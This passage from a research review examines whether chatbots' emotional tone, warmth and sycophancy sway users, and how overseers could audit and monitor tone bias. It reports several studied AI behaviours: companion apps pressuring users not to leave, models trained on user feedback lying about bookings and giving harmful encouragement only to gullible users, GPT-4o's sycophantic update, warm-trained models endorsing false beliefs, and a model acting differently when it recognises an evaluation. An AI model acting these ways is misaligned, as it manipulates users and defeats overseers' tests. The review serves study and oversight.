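- Text was not the unemotional condition. An automated classifier found empathetic responses in 47% of the model's text messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one.
- The two voices differed in content as well as expression, because their system prompts changed both. People also used the engaging voice more for small talk and the neutral one more for advice.
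- The main analysis compared each voice with text and not with the other voice.
- Adjusting for time is risky because the condition affected it. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. If the extra time did harm, the adjustment would hide part of the engaging voice's effect.

The trial's best-known finding is that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But nobody assigned people to heavy use, and people who are becoming lonelier may well talk to a chatbot more. The average participant was a little less lonely after four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the change could be seasonal.

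Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, describe the same trial alongside data on ordinary use. In 398,707 ordinary conversations, most of their emotional indicators were three to ten times as common in voice chats as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the text conversations were more emotional. The most likely explanation is that people who choose voice use it for different things, which is why random assignment matters.

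### Choosing an AI again

Attachment can also show in people's choice of whom to talk to next. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or another participant. In two experiments, they then randomly assigned each person a partner for five minutes, regardless of that preference. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human listeners and AIs had the same instructions to be supportive.

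People who wanted an AI and got one were the most satisfied, scoring about 1.2 points out of 7 higher than those who wanted an AI and got a human. People who had wanted a human did not find the AI significantly more empathetic than human partners, yet a judge model scored the AI's replies to both groups as equally empathetic. Equally empathetic wording can therefore feel different to different readers, which is another reason to score tone separately from its effect. Both groups, however, rated the AI's emotional support more highly after the conversation than they had expected to.

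After the conversation, 70.1% of participants who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. According to the study's participant counts, 67.7% of the AI group and 62.2% of the human group had preferred an AI beforehand. The AI group's preference therefore barely changed, while the human group moved about 17 points towards humans. These changes are approximate because the questions before and after were worded slightly differently. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again, but most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and found it better than they had feared.

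The paper's fourth study finds a clearer shift towards AI. It is not independent evidence, because it analyses the same OpenAI and MIT trial and refers readers to Fang and colleagues for the other outcomes. Over the 28 days, the share who would talk to a chatbot about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would talk to a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The results depended on the topic the researchers had assigned:

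| Conversations | Would choose a chatbot, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| **Open-ended** | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| **Non-personal** | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Because the topics were assigned at random, this is reasonable evidence that talking about personal matters caused the shift. However, fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled reached the final analysis, which weakens the evidence. The study also relied on what people said they would do and did not track whom they actually turned to.

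The evidence on the model's manner is only correlational. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer a chatbot at the end, with the odds almost doubling for each standard deviation increase in validation (odds ratio 1.98). But people who shared more problems were also more likely to prefer one, and sharing a problem invites validation. The validation may have led people to prefer a chatbot, or people who were already opening up may have received more of it.

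### Companion chatbots

Companies sell companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.ai as friends or partners, so attachment is part of the product. In *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues used an emotion classifier to analyse more than 30,000 screenshots of chatbot conversations that users had posted on Reddit. The chatbots' emotional tone mostly followed the users'. When a user's joy score was 0.3 higher, the score of the chatbot's next reply was about 0.1 higher. The link was weaker for anger but in the same direction. Users were more often the first to strongly express seven of the eight emotions studied.

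Some of this apparent mirroring may occur only because the user and the chatbot are discussing the same subject, such as a dead pet. Users also tend to post their strangest or funniest exchanges, and most of the excerpts are only about five turns long. More importantly for the question of influence, Chu and colleagues did not measure how users felt, so the screenshots can't show whether a chatbot that echoes a user's sadness comforts them or makes them feel worse.

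De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, provide better evidence of an effect on behaviour. They first tested how six companion apps respond when a user, played by GPT-4o, says goodbye. Five used emotional pressure in 37% of their replies on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

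They then had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 |
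| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complaining about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Begging the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 |

Every manipulative message made people stay longer, up to six times as long. The paper's abstract says that the tactics raised engagement "by up to 14×", which fits the number of messages, not how long people stayed.

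Emotional tone doesn't seem to explain these differences well. The most effective message, which plays on the fear of missing out, was also one of the calmest and worked by promising information. The begging message, which included the line "I exist solely for you", was the most emotional and kept people for the shortest time of the five. The plain farewell also closed the conversation, while most of the others invited an answer. In a sample of those who wrote back, 75% repeated that they were leaving, so many people seem to have answered out of politeness.

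The tactics were also not very covert. Some participants called the chatbot creepy or asked if it was threatening them. In a later experiment, the tactics made people more likely to see the chatbot as manipulative and to say they would stop using it, especially when the language was needy or coercive. An operator that measured only the next few minutes would miss these effects.

### From tone to mood to decision

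De Freitas and colleagues come closest to tracing the path from message to emotion to behaviour, because they measured participants' emotions as well as their behaviour. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages in all five manipulative conditions, but not for the extra time. Guilt and enjoyment accounted for neither.

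As in the fallacy study, the researchers did not randomise people's feelings, so the emotions may not have caused the behaviour. Participants also reported their feelings only after the chat, and someone who had stayed to hear the "one more thing" might have inferred from this that they were curious. The messages also differed in content, so their effect on feelings can't be attributed to tone alone. In the other studies in this section, Heffner and colleagues measured mood but no later decision, and Shi and colleagues measured preferences without varying the AI's tone.

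A fuller test would give people the same facts in a warm, anxious or flat tone, measure their mood and then offer them a real choice. Asking about mood could weaken the effect, so the tester should ask only half the participants before they choose. To test attachment as well, the experiment would have to run for weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) offers a useful design. The researchers adjusted a model internally to be more or less relationship-seeking. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to it at a fixed setting every weekday for four weeks, and recruited another 1,506 for a single conversation.

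Testing whether an AI's tone changes users' decisions through their mood would take a large experiment, because the effect on decisions is likely to be smaller than the effect on mood. Suppose an anxious voice worsens mood by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of mood shifts a decision by 0.2 standard deviations. If the voice affects decisions only through mood, it shifts them by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 standard deviations. For borrowers split evenly between fixed and variable rates, that is two percentage points, and detecting it would take about 9,800 people per group.

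## Whether preference training makes models more emotional

Preference training makes a model more emotional only if raters favour emotional replies, the reward model learns this from their choices, and the training then amplifies it. Even then, the added emotion may not influence users. The evidence that raters favour emotional replies is mixed. In theory, even a slight preference could change a model's tone a great deal, but the few studies that compared models before and after such training mostly found them less emotional afterwards. In a separate experiment, models made warmer by another method also gave more wrong answers.

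### Do people prefer emotional replies?

The best-known evidence comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. In April 2025 it published an analysis called Sentiment Control, prompted by the impression that newer models had become more emotionally expressive. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the chatbot's side of each conversation as very positive, positive, neutral, negative or very negative, and was told to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful the subject was. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "negative" meant dismissive, critical or frustrated. An anxious voice like the one in the mortgage example does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

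Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative.

These win rates don't show that tone caused the wins, because better models may also write more cheerful replies. Suppose that tone makes no difference and that strong models beat weak ones 75% of the time. If strong models write 80% of the very positive replies but only 30% of the neutral ones, very positive replies will beat neutral ones 62.5% of the time. These figures are invented, but they produce a win rate close to the real 64% without any effect of tone.

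Arena's regression tries to separate tone from quality. It extends the method that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, had used for length and formatting:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + w·z))

Here s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two models, z lists the style differences between their replies (such as length, formatting, emojis and tone), and w is the weight of each difference. Positive tone had a strong positive weight. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Positive tone also kept its weight when Arena left formatting out of the regression, but that is a weaker test, because the weight on tone can then include the effects of formatting.

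The regression controls for differences in quality between models, but not between replies from the same model. A chatbot may sound cheerful when it has a good answer and apologetic when it has none. Arena acknowledges this problem and describes its analysis as observational.

The user's request also seems to affect which tone wins. Very negative replies beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54%. Arena attributes this to some users asking for abuse, with requests such as "Roast me", and voting for the chatbot that obliges. If so, these users are rewarding chatbots for following instructions, and some votes for very positive replies may have the same cause. A preference for enthusiasm in a birthday poem is little evidence of what a borrower wants from a comparison of mortgages.

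Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, found the opposite preference. Across five collections of comparisons, people preferred replies that were less human-like and less warm. The paper measures how human-like a text sounds by using GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how much more probable the text is after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". For warmth, it compares speakers such as "friend" and "mentor" with speakers such as "stranger" and "dictator". The differences were small. The largest was in the PRISM collection, where preferred replies were about 4% less human-like. Greetings were an exception, with preferred replies about 3% more human-like.

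Quality also skews this result, but in the opposite direction. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous. The losing reply begins "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the winning reply starts by listing ways to do it. The comparisons include many early, weak models, which were often friendly instead of answering the question.

In a more direct test, Cheng and colleagues trained a model to sound less human-like and had people compare its replies with the original model's on 500 prompts. People preferred the less human-like model in 40% of cases and the original in 36%, which is not a significant difference. Some found the original more "personable", and others found it "too friendly".

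*How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) came closer to holding content fixed by using only pairs of replies with similar meanings. Friendliness made a significant difference in one of the three collections of comparisons it examined. There, a one-unit increase on the friendliness scale raised a reply's odds of being preferred by 28.9%, which would raise a 50% chance to about 56%. A one-unit increase in richness of information raised the odds by 88.6% in the same collection and 68.3% in another, though the units may not be comparable.

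Four of these results come from the same website at different times. In votes published in 2023, Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred less warm replies, and Chevi and colleagues found no significant effect of friendliness. Chevi and colleagues found their positive effect in votes published in 2024, and Arena found a stronger one in 2025. Tone may matter more now that most replies answer the question well enough. But each study measured tone differently, so the trend may not be real. A randomised comparison of warm and neutral rewrites, with a placebo paraphrase, would be a much better test than more data of this kind.

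### Do reward models learn the preference?

A reward model learns from any feature that tends to distinguish winning replies from losing ones, including ones raters didn't care about. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They had a language model rewrite replies to exaggerate one feature at a time, and compared each rewrite with a second one that removed the feature, as Reber and colleagues do. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

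On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions while the reward models tended to score them higher. Jargon shows how this difference could arise. When only one of two replies in the training data contained jargon, human raters had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time. But on the rewritten pairs, where little but the jargon differed, the reward models' choices failed to match the majority human choice more than half the time.

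Of the five features, sycophancy is the closest to tone, because the exaggerated versions gushed as well as agreed. One told a user who had asked about exercise that the question was insightful and the benefits "truly amazing". Reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, so they did not exaggerate the human preference. But they often chose it in different cases, and before any correction they disagreed with the majority of people on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs.

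The judge models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced human raters with a judge model to save money might therefore train a model to flatter users, even though human raters would have had no preference.

All four reward models were trained on the same set of comparisons, so these results could reflect quirks of that set. They show that a reward model can turn a slight imbalance into a strong preference, but not that this has happened with warmth. The same method could test that directly by using several reward models to score warm and neutral versions of the same replies.

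### How much could training amplify a preference?

Preference training usually has two aims: to raise the average reward, and to keep the model close to how it was before. A number called β sets the balance between them, and a small β lets the model move further. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for the model that best meets both aims (their β is the inverse of the one here):

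new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the new probabilities must still add up to one.

Suppose a model can answer a question warmly or neutrally, and initially answers warmly 20% of the time. Raters prefer the warm version in 64% of comparisons. Under the usual assumption about how rewards relate to preferences, the difference in reward is ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.575. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a warm reply by e^(0.575/0.5), or about 3.16. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.79, so the share of warm replies rises from 20% to about 44%. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 315 and the share rises to about 99%.

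| Warm version wins | Difference in reward | Warm share with β = 0.5 | Warm share with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 14% | 3% |
| 55% | +0.20 | 27% | 65% |
| 64% | +0.575 | 44% | 99% |

All three rows start from a warm share of 20%. With β = 0.1, the trained model is hardly ever warm if raters prefer the warm response 45% of the time, but is warm most of the time if they prefer it 55% of the time. The disagreement between Arena's results and those of Cheng and colleagues therefore matters, even though the preferences are modest.

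The example makes several generous assumptions:

- Tone alone produces the 64% win rate, which Arena did not show.
- Raters have the same preference on every question. In reality, they may want warmth in a greeting and not in a tax calculation.
- The reward model reproduces the raters' preference exactly, and the developer adds no other reward and does not rescale this one. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so β = 0.1 in one company's training may not be comparable with β = 0.1 in another's.
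- Training reaches the optimum. In practice, developers often stop well short of it.

Repeating the training could increase the share of warm responses further. If a developer trains with β = 0.5 three times, starting each time from the previous model, the share rises from 20% to 44%, then 71%, then 89%.

Shapira and colleagues also show that average rewards can be misleading. When training is gentle, a trait becomes more common if replies with that trait score higher on average. When training is strong, a few replies with very high scores can outweigh the rest. For example, if every neutral reply scores 0, while 90% of warm replies score −0.2 and the other 10% score +0.6, warm replies average −0.12. If 20% of replies are warm before training, gentle training (β = 1) lowers that share to about 19%, but strong training (β = 0.1) raises it to about 91%, nearly all of it from the warm replies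 that score +0.6. A developer who checked only the average reward for warmth would wrongly expect strong training to make the model cooler.

The formula multiplies the old probability, so this kind of training can't produce a tone that the model never uses. A rare tone is also hard to reinforce in practice, because training has to sample it first. If a model sounds anxious in 1% of its replies, a batch of 16 samples will contain an anxious one only about 15% of the time.

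Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, ran into this problem when they tried to make models emotional on purpose. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for replies with a particular valence and arousal, scored its attempts automatically, and trained it to prefer those closest to the target. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO, β = 0.1), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained model's replies usually shifted in the requested direction, but not by the requested amount. For each extra point requested, valence rose by only 0.26 points and arousal by only 0.13. A request for the highest possible valence, 1, produced about 0.19.

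Kim and Khalid trace this to the samples, which were rarely very emotional even when the request was extreme. When they requested more extreme emotions in training and drew more samples with greater variety, this raised the figure for valence to 0.40, but the figure for arousal stayed at about 0.14 and varied a lot between runs. They made these changes together, so the effect of each is unclear. They also relied on automatic scores, which are less accurate for arousal, and did not ask readers what they perceived. Still, the experiment suggests that preference training is more likely to produce mild cheerfulness than a markedly anxious voice.

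### Tone before and after training

One way to test whether preference training makes a model more emotional is to score its tone on the same prompts before and after the training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the effects of preference training largely in terms of style, and mentions modern models' extensive use of lists and emojis. But direct measurements of emotional tone are scarce, and they don't support the idea that preference training makes models more emotional in general.

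The most direct measurement comes from *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, in which Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and compared the summaries before and after preference training. The variance of the summaries' sentiment scores fell from 0.210 to 0.121 with a reward model and β = 0.1, and to between 0.141 and 0.168 with DPO. Variance would also fall if every summary became equally cheerful, but three people who compared 50 pairs also found the later summaries more neutral, with average ratings of expressiveness falling from 3.4 to 2.1.

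The paper has problems that make its exact figures hard to trust. According to the formula, a larger β should keep a model closer to where it started, but here the reverse happened, with a variance of 0.184 at β = 0.05 and only 0.073 at β = 0.2. Krasitskii and colleagues take this as evidence that the pull towards the original model suppresses emotion, but they don't explain why staying close to a more expressive model would make the summaries flatter. The abstract also gives a reduction of 30–40%, while the tables imply reductions of 12% to 65%, depending on β. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) reports a similar loss of emotion, but its main figures are identical to this paper's to three decimal places, so it is probably not independent evidence.

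Even if the finding is right, it may not apply to conversation. A good summary of a furious Reddit post can be calm, and raters may well reward that. The same raters might still want a friendly reply when they ask for advice.

In a small test with conversational prompts, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on 500 pairs of replies, chosen at random rather than for their tone, as a control for their main experiment. The model sounded less human-like afterward, as the preferences in those pairs would suggest. But it had already been through its developer's own training, so the test shows the effect of further training and doesn't compare the model with an untrained one.

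They also found that chatbots' replies sound more human-like than ordinary web text, and suggest that this comes from the training that follows the initial learning from web text. The two findings are compatible because developers usually teach a model to hold a conversation by having it imitate good replies before preference training begins. This earlier step could make a model chatty even if preference training then makes it less so.

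The internal activity of one commercial model also suggests that training reduces excitement. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts. Post-training, which follows the initial learning from text, strengthened low-intensity patterns such as "broody" and "reflective" and weakened high-intensity ones such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". However, this post-training included more than preference training, and internal patterns are not the same as the tone that readers perceive. Anthropic also chooses the character it wants Claude to have, so another company's training could have the opposite effect.

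These studies cover few models and measure different things. None of them uses human ratings to compare the tone of saved versions of one conversational model, from just before preference training to the end of it, on a wide range of prompts. Developers have such versions and could run this test cheaply.

### Training on users' own feedback

Paid raters usually compare replies according to written guidelines, while users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and may reward whatever made them feel good. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training on user feedback by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of training, they collected new feedback and trained the model again.

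Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded encouragement. When a booking system failed, the model learned to tell users that their tickets were booked, or to discourage them from travelling.

The model learned to treat users differently, which is the most worrying result for anyone testing tone. In one version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background information suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

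A model could target its tone in the same way, though Williams and colleagues did not measure tone. Suppose a model's share of very warm replies rises from 20% to 99% for the 2% of users who reward warmth most, and stays the same for everybody else. The overall share would rise by only 1.6 percentage points, which a test on average users would probably miss.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't measure how often real users would reward it. They describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The experiment's main lesson is that a model can learn in training to identify even a small group of users who reward something harmful, if those users are easy to recognise.

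OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real case from a few months later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began to restore the previous version the next day.

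The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

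This is the clearest public example of user feedback apparently pushing a widely used model towards pleasing people. It isn't a clean test of tone, because the update combined several changes, including to the model's memory of users, and OpenAI published no tone scores from before and after. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The problem was also as much in the content as in the tone, since a chatbot that urges someone to act on impulse is giving bad advice in any tone. But the testers noticed the change in tone before anyone had measured the change in substance, so an unexplained change in tone may be a useful warning.

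### When training for warmth changes the answers

The last step in the argument is that a more emotional model influences its users. People's votes for a reply are poor evidence of this, because they can like a reply without acting on it. In the experiments described earlier, tone alone had small or undetectable effects on decisions, and in the flood experiment a warm assistant was less persuasive unless it also tailored its answers. But training that targets tone can also change what a model says, and false statements can mislead people in any tone.

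In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their meaning or accuracy. They then trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) to imitate the rewritten replies. This is supervised fine-tuning, not preference training, because nobody compares replies and there is no reward. The experiment therefore can't show that preference training makes models warmer. It can only show what may happen to a model's answers when the model is made warmer.

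The original and warm models then answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human graders' marks. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

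The gap also depended on what users added to the question:

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Users who said they were sad therefore faced a gap about 60% larger than users who added nothing. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. Warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with a false belief. The University of Oxford's press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example. Asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, an original model replied that he killed himself in Berlin in 1945. The warm version invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history" and said that declassified documents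 supported the idea.

The paper's abstract and the press release both report that warm models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors. That range most likely describes particular models on particular tasks. It can't be the average effect, which was 7.4 points on plain questions and reached only 12.1 in the worst combination above. Such gaps are plausible, since instructing Qwen-32b to be warm raised its error rate by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs, and instructions generally had a weaker effect than training. The average is the better figure to quote. It is still a large effect, because many of the original error rates were low. Relative to those rates, errors rose by 60% on average.

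Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the original models on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

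The most important control was to train three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself make models less accurate. An overseer who tested only for a general loss of ability would have missed the problem.

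It is less clear that warmth in the narrow sense was the cause. The researchers counted "validating language" as part of warmth, along with empathy and informality, and a model that learns to validate users may easily learn to agree with them. The rewrites could also have changed the content slightly. The researchers checked a sample of 50, but in Chen and Eger's experiment GPT-4o sometimes lost facts when it changed a text's emotion, even when it kept the overall meaning. If the warm rewrites sometimes softened corrections, the models would have learned to do so too. The cold control doesn't exclude this, because cold rewrites would be unlikely to soften anything. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

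The distinction may not matter much to a developer, because the usual ways of making a model friendlier involve the same kind of language. It matters more to someone testing whether tone covertly steers users, since a warm model might change borrowers' decisions by agreeing with their mistaken beliefs about interest rates rather than through its tone.

The loss of accuracy may also depend on how developers build the training data. Cheung and Yang (June 2026) reply to this work in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, arguing that ordinary warm conversations teach a model to go along with pleasant users. They rewrote the users' messages to sound sceptical and blunt, and the assistant's replies to be warm but calming, so that the training data showed the assistant staying friendly under pressure. They tested four small models with prompts designed to obtain harmful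 answers.

Generic warm training, using Ibrahim and colleagues' method, made two of the four models more likely to give harmful answers to these prompts. Training on the new data made all four warmer and less likely to give harmful answers than before training. Rewriting only the users' messages recovered much of the safety but left the models no warmer, or even made them cooler, so the calming replies were also necessary.

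This shows that warm training need not make a model more compliant, but it doesn't show that such training can preserve accuracy. Cheung and Yang tested whether models refused harmful requests, not whether they corrected false beliefs. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Part of their scoring counted any reply containing refusal language as safe. In their example of a warm refusal, a model asked about torture apologises, says it isn't sure what the user means and offers to help if they explain. A better test of the original problem would give models trained on the new data Ibrahim and colleagues' questions, including the users' sadness and false beliefs.

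## How an overseer could detect a tone that favours one choice

A uniformly cheerful assistant describes every mortgage in the same bright voice, so its tone gives borrowers no obvious reason to prefer one deal. An assistant that is cheerful about fixed rates and flat about variable ones might sway them. An overseer who scores only the replies about fixed rates can't tell the two assistants apart, because both sound cheerful there. The difference appears only in a comparison:

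tone gap = tone score of the text about one option − tone score of the matched text about the other

If an assistant's descriptions of fixed and variable rates both score 4.2 on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, the gap in tone is 0. If fixed rates score 4.2 and variable rates score 3.4, the gap is 0.8. An overseer needs to measure the gap separately for valence, arousal and warmth, since a model could describe both options positively but sound excited about only one.

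### The tone-gap audit

The auditor writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the option the user favours. One prompt might be "I'm a nurse with a £200,000 mortgage and I'm leaning towards a fixed rate. What should I know?" The other would say "variable" instead of "fixed". An assistant that encourages whatever users favour will sound about equally warm in both replies, so comparing them largely cancels out this kind of sycophancy.

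Each prompt should start a new conversation, so that one answer can't affect the other. The pairs should cover users with different jobs, savings and moods, because a gap in tone may appear only for some of them. If two lenders offer the same deal, the auditor can use identical figures in both prompts and change only the lender's name. The figures then can't explain a gap, though information about the lenders' reputations in the model's training data still might.

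The auditor then scores each reply's tone and checks its content, using the instruments and fact lists described earlier. If the replies about variable rates mention three drawbacks and those about fixed rates mention one, the auditor should report this as a difference in content, separately from the tone gap.

Here is an invented example. An auditor collects 400 pairs and subtracts the score for the variable-rate reply from the score for the fixed-rate reply in each pair. The differences average 0.3 points in favour of fixed rates, with a standard deviation of 0.8. So:

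standard error = 0.8 / √400 = 0.04

t = 0.3 / 0.04 = 7.5

The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.22 to 0.38, and a t of 7.5 would almost never arise by chance. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the variable-rate reply is still more positive in about 35% of pairs, so a reader could not detect the gap from a handful of conversations.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes differences between scenarios. If the scores of single replies have a standard deviation of 1, comparing 400 fixed-rate replies with 400 unrelated variable-rate replies gives a standard error of 0.07. The auditor would need about 1,250 replies of each kind to reduce the error to 0.04.

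The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, which they often aren't. An auditor might write 40 scenarios and run each ten times. If the differences within a scenario correlate at 0.2, the standard error rises to about 0.067 and the interval widens to between 0.17 and 0.43. Running the same few prompts thousands of times would give a very precise estimate for those prompts but little information about others.

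### What a gap does not prove

One option may deserve a warmer description than the other. A model that described a payday loan and a cheap credit-union loan with equal enthusiasm would show no difference in tone, but it would serve borrowers badly.

To test whether a gap in tone is justified, the auditor can vary the facts that determine which option is better. In some scenarios, the household has no savings and a rise in rates would push it into arrears. In others, it plans to sell the house in a year and would pay a large penalty for leaving a fixed mortgage early. The tone should favour the fixed rate in the first group and the variable rate in the second. If the model still writes more positively about fixed rates in the second group, the gap is much harder to justify. Independent advisers could also write about the same scenarios, to show how large a gap competent people produce.

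The auditor also can't tell from a gap alone where the tone came from. If the auditor can query the same model without the lender's system prompt, comparing the two gaps will help. A gap of 0.3 with the prompt and 0.05 without it would suggest that most of the gap comes from the lender's instructions, though not that the lender intended it.

A gap of zero doesn't prove that an assistant is neutral either. An assistant that sounds anxious about every mortgage has no gap, but its tone could still push borrowers towards whichever deal feels safer. An average can also hide gaps that run in opposite directions for different users, or a gap that appears only for a small group, such as the 2% of simulated users whom the model learned to target in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

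### Auditing from outside

An outside auditor who can only send queries can still run the whole audit. The audit should test the product that customers use, because the underlying model may sound different without the operator's system prompt and stored user information. The auditor can create accounts with different histories but can't know whether these resemble the accounts of customers who get a different tone.

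A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In their study of emotion concepts at Anthropic, Sofroniew and colleagues had to run a blackmail scenario on an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version often showed signs of recognising the evaluation and did not blackmail anyone. Hundreds of prompt pairs that differ by one word could also look like a test, so an auditor should vary the wording from pair to pair and spread the queries over time.

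### Monitoring with a provider's logs

A provider can avoid unrepresentative test accounts by examining real conversations, but users who ask about different options may also differ in mood. Borrowers who ask about variable rates may already be more worried, and a model that mirrors their tone will sound more anxious about them. The provider can avoid this problem by taking real opening messages, with users' permission, and running each one through the model twice with only the option changed. This gives matched pairs that reflect how customers write.

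Providers may also want a monitor that flags individual conversations. Suppose that tone steers users in 1% of chats, and that a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. In 100,000 chats, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steered** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Not steered** | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| **Total** | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

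Of the 5,850 flagged chats, 900, or about 15%, are real cases. The monitor is fairly accurate, but so many chats contain no steering that a small error rate produces most of the flags. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of real cases to about 65%, while catching every steered chat instead of 90% would raise it only to about 17%.

The same monitor works much better on groups of chats. Suppose one lender's assistant steers users in 20% of its chats. The monitor would flag about 22% of all its chats, compared with 5% for an assistant that never steers. In 500 chats, that is 110 flags instead of 25, a difference far larger than chance would produce. A provider could therefore use flags to decide which operators or model versions to audit, without accusing anyone based on a single chat.

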